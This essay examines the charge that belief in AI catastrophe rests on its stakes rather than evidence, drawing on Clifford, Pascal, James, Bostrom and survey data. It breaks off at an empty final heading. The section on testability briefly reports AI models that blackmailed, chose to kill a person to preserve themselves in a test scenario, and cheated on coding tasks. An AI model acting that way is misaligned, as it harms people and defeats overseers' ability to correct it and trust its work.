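# The intellectual-integrity objection to believing in AI catastrophe because of its stakes

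## Clifford, Pascal and James on believing without enough evidence

Some researchers and writers hold that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently unable to recover. Critics question their intellectual integrity, saying that people accept such claims because so much would be lost if they were true, and that the evidence alone would not have convinced them. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over whether the size of a possible gain or loss can be a reason to believe something, and both sides take much of their vocabulary from Blaise Pascal, W. K. Clifford and William James.

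### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford told the story of a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, poorly built and often in need of repair. Suggestions that it may not be seaworthy trouble the owner, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reassures himself that it has survived many storms, that Providence will look after the families aboard, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

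Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths. Sincerity does not help the man, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him." Clifford then changes the ending. Suppose the ship was sound after all, and made this voyage and many others safely. The owner is no less guilty, Clifford answers; he has merely not been found out. What counts is how a person came by a belief, and the owner came by his in the same way in both stories, by stifling doubts that he ought to have looked into. (Clifford also denies that one can condemn the sending of the ship and spare the belief behind it.)

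Clifford draws from this case the principle that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Philosophers now use "evidentialism" for the general view that what one believes should depend only on one's evidence. The shipowner is also wrong to avoid evidence he could easily have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) lists the ban on ignoring or lightly dismissing relevant evidence separately, as "Clifford's Other Principle", in a wording by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Someone might follow this second principle but break the first by reading everything on both sides of the AI question and still believing more than the reading supports.

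Clifford holds alarm and complacency to the same standard. His shipowner believes without enough evidence that his ship is safe, so he resembles a company that persuades itself its product is harmless much more than a person who fears human extinction. Clifford's second case, which people retell less often, is more useful to critics of AI alarm. Agitators on an island accuse the followers of a minority religion of using unfair means to teach its doctrines to children, and even of stealing children from their families. A commission finds the accused innocent, on evidence the agitators could have obtained themselves. As with the shipowner, Clifford then varies the ending, so that a later and better inquiry proves the accused guilty, and he still refuses to acquit the agitators.

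Clifford compares unsupported belief to theft to explain why it is wrong even when it hurts no particular person. If I steal money from a man, he may not feel the loss, or he might have spent it badly, but I have still made myself dishonest. Theft ruins a society less through the missing property than by making it a den of thieves. Similarly, an unsupported belief may turn out true, or may never lead to any act, but it still makes the believer more credulous, and a society of credulous people loses "the habit of testing things and inquiring into them". Credulity also affects what others are willing to say. If I believe things because they are pleasant, my friends will learn to tell me pleasant things. According to The Encyclopedia of Philosophy of Religion's *Clifford, William Kingdon* (2021), Clifford derives a moral duty to follow the evidence from social harms of this sort, and religious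 belief is his thinly veiled target.

The argument seems to me too weak for the words "always" and "everywhere".

Clifford's argument rests on the claim that believing without enough evidence corrupts our habits, but he offers no evidence that a single unsupported belief, held once, corrupts anyone. It is also an argument from consequences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* classes it as a moral pragmatic argument. If believing without evidence is wrong because of the harm it does, preventing a greater harm might justify it. The same entry describes a thought experiment in which extraterrestrials seize Clifford and will destroy humankind unless he comes to hold a belief for which he lacks adequate evidence. They give him pills that produce the belief for 24 hours. It is hard to think he would do wrong by taking them, but neither the threat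 nor the pills give him any evidence that the belief is true.

That story involves two kinds of reason. An evidential reason bears on whether a claim is true. Rot in the hull, for example, is an evidential reason to believe that the ship will sink. A pragmatic reason for belief is a benefit of holding the belief, or a harm from lacking it, that does not bear on its truth. The owner's peace of mind was a pragmatic reason to believe his ship was sound. In these terms, the critics' charge is that people treat the stakes of AI, which are at most a pragmatic reason, as if they were evidence.

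### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Understanding Pascal's argument requires two more terms. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet on a fair coin that gains $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails has an expected value of ($2 × ½) + (−$1 × ½), or 50 cents.

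In *Pensées*, the notes he left unfinished at his death in 1662, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal starts from the claim that reason cannot settle whether God exists. He also claims that no one can decline to bet: "you must wager. It is not optional." He therefore compares the possible gains and losses. The table below follows the modern reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, where *p* is one's credence that God exists and *a*, *b* and *c* are any finite values.

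| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *a* | ∞ × *p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = ∞ |
| Wager against God | *b* | *c* | *bp* + *c*(1 − *p*), which is finite |

An infinite reward multiplied by any credence above zero is still infinite, so the calculation favours wagering for God whatever the other numbers are. Evidence against God makes no difference unless it reduces the credence to zero. The best-known reply, the many-gods objection, is that the same reasoning supports wagering for any deity who offers an infinite reward. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason just as well this way. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek have raised another objection, that wagering for God is not the only act with infinite expected value. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager also has it, since half of infinity is still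 infinity. So does ignoring the matter and going out for a hamburger, provided there is some chance of ending up a believer anyway. The calculation therefore can't rank any of these acts above the others.

The table contains no evidence about whether God exists, and Pascal does not claim that it does. Anselm and Aquinas had offered proofs of God's existence, but Pascal concludes only that one ought to believe, or at least try to. He imagines a listener who accepts the arithmetic but protests that he is by nature unable to believe. Pascal advises him to do as earlier converts did, taking holy water and having masses said: "Even this will naturally make you believe, and deaden your acuteness." Some readers think the wager recommends a way of life more than a belief, but Pascal chooses that way of life because it produces belief. He is knowingly recommending roughly what Clifford's shipowner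 did, which was to acquire a sincere conviction by managing his own mind instead of examining the evidence.

A similar problem arises with finite payoffs in cases of Pascal's mugging, where a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to require a sacrifice. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, compared with the one that the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

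The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill people if refused. The number of threatened deaths has far more digits than the universe has atoms. A very short formula can express such a number, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would not pay, but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

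People made arguments of this kind about public policy long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised a proposal to ban all recombinant DNA research if there were "even the smallest possibility" of its creating a bacterium against which humans would be helpless. More recently, people have extended the term "Pascal's mugging" to arguments about AI. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, calls it a "bastardized" use of the term to apply it to any argument that weighs low odds against huge stakes, such as one based on a low chance of thwarting unsafe AI. That criticism is fair. One chance in fifty and one in 10 quadrillion are both low, but the arithmetic looks like a trick only when the odds are as small as the mugger's.

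### James's reply to Clifford

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James defended a right to believe ahead of the evidence, though a narrower one than the title suggests. He calls a choice between two hypotheses an option, and limits the right to options that are live, forced and momentous. An option is live if both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. It is forced if the person cannot avoid choosing. Going out with an umbrella or without one is not a forced option, because one can stay at home, but accepting a truth or going without it is. An option is momentous if it involves a unique opportunity, a large stake or an irreversible step, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

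James says that when an option meets all three conditions and the evidence cannot settle it, our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and wishes, may and must decide. Leaving the question open is also a decision, and carries "the same risk of losing the truth". He does not permit belief against the evidence. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, if a preponderance of evidence later favours one side, the believer must accept that side.

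James has mixed views of Pascal's wager. He thinks a faith adopted after such a "mechanical calculation" would lack the soul of real faith, and says that in God's place he would enjoy denying such believers their reward. He also thinks the wager cannot persuade someone for whom masses and holy water are a dead hypothesis. But he allows that to someone already inclined to believe in them, it "seems a regular clincher".

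James disagrees with Clifford about what a seeker of knowledge should aim for. He distinguishes two duties, to gain truth and to avoid error, which can conflict, since a man who believes nothing avoids mistakes but learns nothing. Clifford puts avoiding error first, and James likens him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. Evidence cannot settle how to weigh the two duties against each other, so James thinks Clifford's strictness itself expresses a feeling, a "private horror of becoming a dupe".

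James's best examples are beliefs that help to make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a train because they count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If every passenger believed that the rest would rise with him, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a patient who has read that people who firmly expect to survive cancer are more likely to do so. Pascal's case is different because believing in God does not bring God into existence, and the infinite reward comes only if God already exists. James says we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth" about physical nature, and he recommends keeping an open mind there until the evidence is in.

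Belief in AI catastrophe meets James's conditions only in part. It is a live option for many people, and few options could be more momentous. But it is doubtful that the option is forced, since a person can hold a credence of 0.05 or 0.4 without either accepting the claim or going without it. Even Clifford thought it could be a duty "to act upon probabilities" where belief would be premature. Evidence about AI also keeps arriving, so it is odd to treat the question as one that evidence cannot settle.

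Unlike the trust among James's train passengers, belief in AI catastrophe does not help make itself true. Any usefulness it has comes from leading people to take precautions, and if those precautions work, the catastrophe never comes and the belief was false. The useful belief is the conditional one that catastrophe will come unless people act. Believing this does not make it true, and it helps only if it is already true, because precautions against a nonexistent danger use up resources for no benefit. This makes it closer to Pascal's wager, but with finite stakes, than to James's train.

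In some cases, believing in AI catastrophe could help bring it about, which is a pragmatic reason to avoid the belief. A developer who is sure that somebody will build a dangerous system anyway may race to build it first, and people who are sure that nothing can be done may do nothing. The closest match to James's train passengers is the hopeful belief that rival companies and governments will hold back if each trusts the others to do the same.

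## The charge that stakes are standing in for evidence, and the reply that the evidence is there

Critics of AI alarm seldom set out their charge premise by premise, so the version below is a reconstruction. Its standard comes from Clifford, and the rest comes from recent critics who each make part of the charge.

1. The size of a harm is no evidence that the harm will happen.
2. Some people believe in AI catastrophe because it would be so large, and their evidence alone would not have convinced them.
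3. So they believe in it on insufficient evidence.
4. Believing on insufficient evidence is a failure of intellectual integrity, even when the belief turns out to be true.
5. So these people have failed in intellectual integrity, and would still have failed if the catastrophe came.

It is hard to deny that the size of a possible harm is no evidence that it will happen. If anything, larger harms are often less likely. Large asteroids, for example, hit the Earth less often than small ones. It is much harder to establish that the stakes convinced people, because that is a claim about what caused their beliefs. A critic would have to show that the same people, given equally good evidence of a minor harm, would not have believed in it. Showing that the stakes caught their interest is not enough. A doctor may order a scan because a lump could be cancer, and then believe that it is cancer because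 of the scan. Someone who studies AI for years because everyone's life may depend on it is in the same position, provided that the studying is what convinces them.

The argument also needs adjusting for people who assign a probability to catastrophe without believing it will happen. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% thinks it probably won't happen. The charge against that researcher has to be that the stakes pushed the estimate up to 10% when the evidence supports, say, 1%.

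People who judge acts by their consequences, as many who worry about AI do, have grounds for keeping Clifford's standard, even though the case of the extraterrestrials' pills may make it look like something only a purist would accept. Nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, so the most anyone can do is choose what looks best on the available evidence. Suppose one drug will either cure a patient completely or kill him, and the doctor cannot tell which, while another will certainly help a little. The doctor should prescribe the second drug, even if the first would have cured him. That kind of choice requires an accurate view of the evidence, and an unsupported belief distorts that view. The distortion would do no harm if the belief never affected a later decision, but nobody can know in advance that it won't.

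The damage may also spread to other beliefs. People cannot believe things at will, as Pascal's listener complained, so to hold a belief that the evidence does not support, they usually have to persuade themselves that it does. That means lowering their standard of good evidence, which leads them to accept other beliefs that they never set out to acquire. This explains how the credulity that Clifford feared could develop, but not how often it does, and a consequentialist would want to know that before agreeing that the rule has no exceptions.

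This argument threatens James's position more than he seems to have noticed. He claimed a right to believe "at our own risk", but the passengers bore the risk of the shipowner's belief. A false alarm about AI would likewise harm people who never shared it, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI could have helped to find, though false confidence that AI is safe could harm them more.

### A wager about building AI

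A writer who models an argument about AI on Pascal's wager should be the most likely to commit the fault that the critics describe. The philosopher Derek Leben begins *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) with a 2008 lawsuit in which the chemist Otto Rossler objected that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none called it impossible. Leben asks how probable the destruction of humanity has to be before it outweighs the benefits of a technology.

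He sets out an argument against creating AI, which starts from the premise that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. The second premise is that there is a plausible chance of AI destroying humanity, which would be an infinite loss. The conclusion is that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The word "plausible" is meant to exclude cases like Rossler's black hole.

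Leben's conclusion is about what to build. He doesn't ask anyone to believe that AI will destroy humanity, and he sets aside the objection that it is wrong to believe in God for the sake of a payoff, which he considers irrelevant. He argues that catastrophe is plausible from Bostrom's claim about AI values, not from the size of the catastrophe. Bostrom argues that a very powerful AI could have any of a wide variety of values, which would probably conflict with human ones sooner or later.

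After that, Leben's argument does depend on the stakes, with odd results. He also finds it plausible that humanity could die out because it failed to build an AI that could have saved it from some other threat. He treats the two infinite losses as cancelling out, and concludes that ordinary benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, favour building AI. But infinite losses do not cancel. They make it impossible to rank the two choices by expected value, which is the problem Duff and Hájek found in Pascal's wager. If the losses are finite, however large, it matters which catastrophe is more probable, and only evidence can settle that. Leben offers little evidence. He gives no figure for his threshold of plausibility, and describes his view that the second catastrophe passes it as "only a personal credence".

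### Small probabilities and missing records

People who work on AI safety usually answer comparisons with Pascal's wager by citing the probabilities they assign to catastrophe. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, on the blog Thing of Things, Ozy Brennan describes asking such people how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade. They say 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them says one in a sextillion and then argues that the vast number of future lives makes up for the low probability. Brennan's own estimate, if forced to choose, is about 1%. That is roughly the share of Americans who are in prison or jail, and people reason about probabilities of that size every day.

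The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) makes the same point in a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He has just argued that AI poses an existential risk (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) because the probability of such an outcome is not zero. That conclusion is weak by itself, since almost nothing has a probability of zero. So he adds that he does not mean a tiny probability and does not make wager-type arguments. He puts the risk over the next 100 years near 10%, the figure suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord.

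This reply addresses one meaning of "Pascalian", which is relying on odds as tiny as those in Pascal's mugging. But many sceptics who use the word object to changing laws and lives on the strength of credences that have no empirical record behind them, whatever their size. Advocates who answer that the probabilities are fairly large don't address this objection, because without such a record an estimate of 50% is no better founded than one of 1%.

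Brennan gives a reason, unrelated to wagers, to suspect that the probability estimates are too high. People who look into the evidence take jobs trying to prevent extinction if they conclude it is near, and otherwise do something else. Within the field, a person whose colleagues say 99% can feel moderate at 50%.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

In September 2026, people began to argue publicly about where probability estimates for AI catastrophe come from. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

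Within days, the engineer Jake Gold called such claims "wildly irresponsible" in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). Gold argues that lay people who hear a percentage from someone with Hubinger's title take it for an expert estimate, but that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. During the Covid pandemic, by contrast, epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks and reason from well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold thinks Hubinger's figure comes mostly from prior opinion and judgment. He doesn't object to people warning about AI and explaining how it could go wrong, as long as they leave out the number.

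Gold is right that the figure isn't based on an observed frequency, but neither is any rival figure, including one close to zero, and a government that hears no number must still decide how seriously to take the danger. Leaving the number out also makes a warning harder to check. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Christiano's wording is what Gold asks for, but one reader could take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 50%.

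In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) considers both sides of the difficulty. P(doom) is shorthand for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found many experts' forecasts too vague to hold them to account. Tetlock's remedy was to define the outcome precisely, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

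Tetlock is now involved in a partial solution, a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. In it, AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths up to a tenth of the world's population. If the smaller disasters happen, people can observe them and learn something about the larger ones. According to Harford, these forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. That conflicts with Hubinger's estimate. An AI that killed everyone within ten years would have killed a billion people well before 2050, so anyone who gives the first more than a 10% chance must give the second more than 10% too.

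The forecasters could be the ones who are wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. But these predictions were about what AI can do, and a forecaster could underestimate that and still be right about whether AI will kill people.

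The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a broader complaint some years earlier. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused people who fear extinction by AI of a "bad epistemic habit" in which they start from a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from them, adding one dubious assumption after another. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous.

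Pinker argues that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He reminds Pinker of a 2022 debate about early models that could not add one trophy to two. Pinker doubted that scaling up would fix such failures, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. Alexander also cites studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates, and points out that the AI models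 best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

All of this is evidence that AI will surpass people, but it bears much less directly on whether such an AI would kill them. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the probability of that outcome at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls odds of this kind "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*).

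Gold attributes these credences to prior opinion, and Pinker attributes them to moods and abstract reasoning. Harford adds that people sometimes make predictions to win attention or a reputation. If any of them is right, the people who state these credences have too little evidence for them. But it would not follow that the size of the catastrophe convinced them, which is the part of the charge borrowed from Pascal.

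### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the best-known case for AI catastrophe has no evidence behind it. They co-founded the AI company Mechanize and, like the shipowner, have an interest in the answer, since critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They are criticizing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very unlike ours, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

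Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about present systems and could turn out wrong. They do not demand to see a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by this reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They call the method closer to theology than to science, because it uses long, untestable chains of reasoning to support claims about ultrapowerful beings that do not exist.

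Yudkowsky and Soares do list some observations in an online appendix. They include an AI model that resorted to blackmail, several that chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed, and one that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are rare and very human failings, so they count against the idea of alien drives. This answer is hard to reconcile with their charge of unfalsifiability, since a theory that observations can count against is falsifiable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that AI as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had allowed for it all along. Whether the drives are alien also matters less than Barnett and colleagues suppose, because, as one reader of the essay commented, a superintelligent human with selfish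 preferences could be disastrous too.

Another reader objected that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so for now people can only argue for them from premises. Clifford would not have ruled this out, because he allowed inferences that go beyond experience if they assume that nature is uniform. But each uncertain premise makes the conclusion less certain. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That is far below the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but well above Hubinger's 10%. Pinker's complaint about chains of dubious assumptions is therefore a much stronger objection to being sure of catastrophe than to giving it a one-in-ten chance.

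Häggström's paper gives an example of adjusting a credence by argument. He considers the hope that a superintelligent AI would discover the true morality and so refrain from killing us. This requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical of the combination, but he gives it some probability and accepts that this lowers the probability of catastrophe. One can dispute the probability he gives it, but he doesn't base the adjustment on how many people would die.

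### What a survey of researchers can show

A person who cannot judge such arguments may want to know what AI researchers think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains its design in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team wrote to around 20,000 people, of whom about 15% responded. It paid those who took part and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so as not to attract people already worried about extinction.

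One survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents were randomly assigned a version limited to the next 100 years, and others a version limited to catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the unrestricted question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. One of the narrower versions drew a median of 10%. A narrower risk cannot be more probable than the broader risk that includes it, so the two medians cannot both be good estimates.

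Researchers' estimates may have risen since. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that more than half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 round gave at least 10%. Most of them were academics with no company affiliation, which makes it hard to dismiss the figure as marketing.

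Some of these people may have been thinking of outcomes short of extinction, because the wording includes severe disempowerment. Other surveys count much smaller harms as catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, where catastrophic meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

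Survey results also depend heavily on who answers and how the question is presented. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. Grace mentions an experiment in which people first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. She notes that researchers have seen this effect only once, and doubts that it explains her results, since someone who means a tiny fraction of 1% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

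*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a critical essay, dismisses the whole exercise, arguing that counting experts who share the same biases is a poor substitute for evidence. Clifford was less severe, and allowed belief on another person's word if there was reason to think that the person was honest, was in a position to know, and had used that position properly. There is little reason to doubt the researchers' honesty, and they know a great deal about AI. But nobody has experience of AI catastrophes, and Grace herself regards the answers as rough guesses. The answers are good evidence against the once common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they give an outsider some reason to look into the danger, but they are weak evidence for any particular number.

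The survey answers are even weaker evidence of why the researchers hold their opinions, because a percentage does not show how someone arrived at it. Grace did ask how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it only a little or very little gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. She reasonably takes this as a sign that people already committed to worrying about AI did not inflate the result. It also means that many respondents had not examined the question much before estimating the chance of humanity's end. Clifford would not have accepted their testimony, but it is hard to argue that they were swayed by stakes they had hardly considered.

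## Acting on expected value without believing in catastrophe

Someone can admit that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is thin, not believe that one will happen, and still think that preventing it is worth a great deal of money. Homeowners buy fire insurance without believing that their houses will burn down. If people who work on AI safety think this way, the critics have misread them, because they use the evidence to judge how probable a catastrophe is and consider the stakes only when they decide what to do about it.

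### Clifford, Russell and Jeffrey

Clifford allowed for this when he assured readers that his rule would not paralyse them. He wrote of a duty "to act upon probabilities", because by acting and watching what happens, people get evidence that may justify a belief later. That reason applies to a government that pays for tests of AI systems, since the results can help to show whether the danger is real. It doesn't apply to a treaty that halted AI development, which would produce little evidence about whether AI would have killed anyone. The treaty's supporters need a different reason, and the obvious one is the size of the possible loss.

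Clifford also imagines the shipowner saying that he is perfectly certain his ship is sound but will have it examined anyway. Clifford agrees that the owner should have it examined, but doubts that a man with a strong belief on one side can investigate as fairly as a man who is in doubt. This is an argument for holding a probability of AI catastrophe instead of a conviction, whichever side one leans towards.

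In an essay on pragmatism reprinted in *Philosophical Essays* (1910), Bertrand Russell accuses James of confusing acting with believing. A traveller who reaches a fork with no signpost and nobody to ask has to take one of the roads to get where he is going, so he picks one without believing that it is the right one. According to Russell, scientists who spend years testing an idea are in a similar position. They need only believe that the idea has some chance of being true, and believing more than that is a hindrance because it makes them slow to give it up.

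Russell replaces James's two duties with a single duty to believe each proposition to the degree that the known evidence makes it probable. He adds that the importance of a question affects how much trouble we should take to find evidence about it.

He also thought partial belief was safer. Someone wholly convinced of something momentous may feel justified in persecuting those who deny it, while someone who only partly believes it has no justification for doing definite harm for a gain that may be illusory. Expected value reasoning removes this protection once the stakes are large enough. Even someone who isn't a fanatic can then justify doing serious and definite harm because of a 2% chance that everyone will die.

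Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) argues that scientists should give probabilities and leave decisions to the people who use their results. Jeffrey was answering Richard Rudner, who had argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey considers a batch of polio vaccine that has passed tests on a sample. Someone might be confident enough in the batch to inoculate pet monkeys but not children, so a scientist who simply declared it safe or unsafe could not serve both a vet and a physician. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should give both of them the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

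He also describes a skater who has a credence of 0.8 that the ice on a lake will hold. If skating is worth 1 and falling in is worth −1, the expected value of trying the ice is (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −1) = 0.6, so the skater should go. If the water is deep and very cold, so that falling in is worth −10, the expected value drops to (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × −10) = −1.2, and the skater should stay off the ice. But the depth of the water doesn't affect whether the ice will hold, so the skater's credence is still 0.8.

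### Bostrom's calculations

Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to the whole future of humanity in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimates that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the local supercluster of galaxies. He still advises utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, to "Minimize existential risk!" rather than develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can hasten or delay settlement only by years or decades. Even 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom reckons that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

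The paper gives no estimate of how likely extinction is. Its conclusion requires only that people can change the probability, and that the lives of people who might never exist count in full. If those lives don't, Bostrom writes, extinction would mean that each of the six billion people alive when he wrote would lose about 40 years. He puts that loss in the same range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, unless some of those people might live long enough to benefit from space settlement.

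Ten years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made a more modest calculation that leaves out space travel. Suppose that the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. At roughly a century per life, that allows for

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Reducing the risk of extinction by that amount therefore saves

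10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives,

or 100 million, which is a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

When Bostrom writes in the paper that perhaps the strongest reason for judging existential risk "to be significant is the extreme magnitude of the values at stake", he means that the risk is worth acting on. A hasty reader could easily take the sentence on its own to mean that the risk is likely because the stakes are high, which is the mistake the critics describe. But Bostrom goes on to explain that even a small probability of such a catastrophe could matter greatly in practice, and he defines probability as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the available evidence.

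Bostrom then repeats the exercise with 10⁵² future lives, lived by minds running on computers, and gives that figure a 1% chance of being correct. He says that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. In *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a reader says they can't make sense of this. The reader was right to be puzzled. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰, so Bostrom's answer is too small by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error doesn't change his conclusion, which should worry anyone who finds the argument persuasive, because learning that a safety project works a thousand times less well than its founders hoped wouldn't change it either.

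Bostrom's dialogue about Pascal and the mugger shows where such reasoning seems to go wrong. Pascal never believes that the mugger has magical powers. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that he will lose his money, but pays because he sees "no flaw in your mathematics". Clifford could not fault Pascal's beliefs. Keeping the stakes out of belief may save people from credulity, but it won't stop them from paying the mugger.

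The dialogue also suggests that the trick depends on asking for a probability before naming the promise. While the mugger is offering money, Bostrom's Pascal lowers his credence as the offers rise. He allows one chance in 1,000 that the man will come back with 100 livres, but thinks 20,000 livres much less likely, since he doubts that the man has so much. He is right to lower his credence, because a bigger promise can be harder to keep. The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. He names the promise only after Pascal has given a figure, so he can make it as large as he needs.

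### Counting the stakes once

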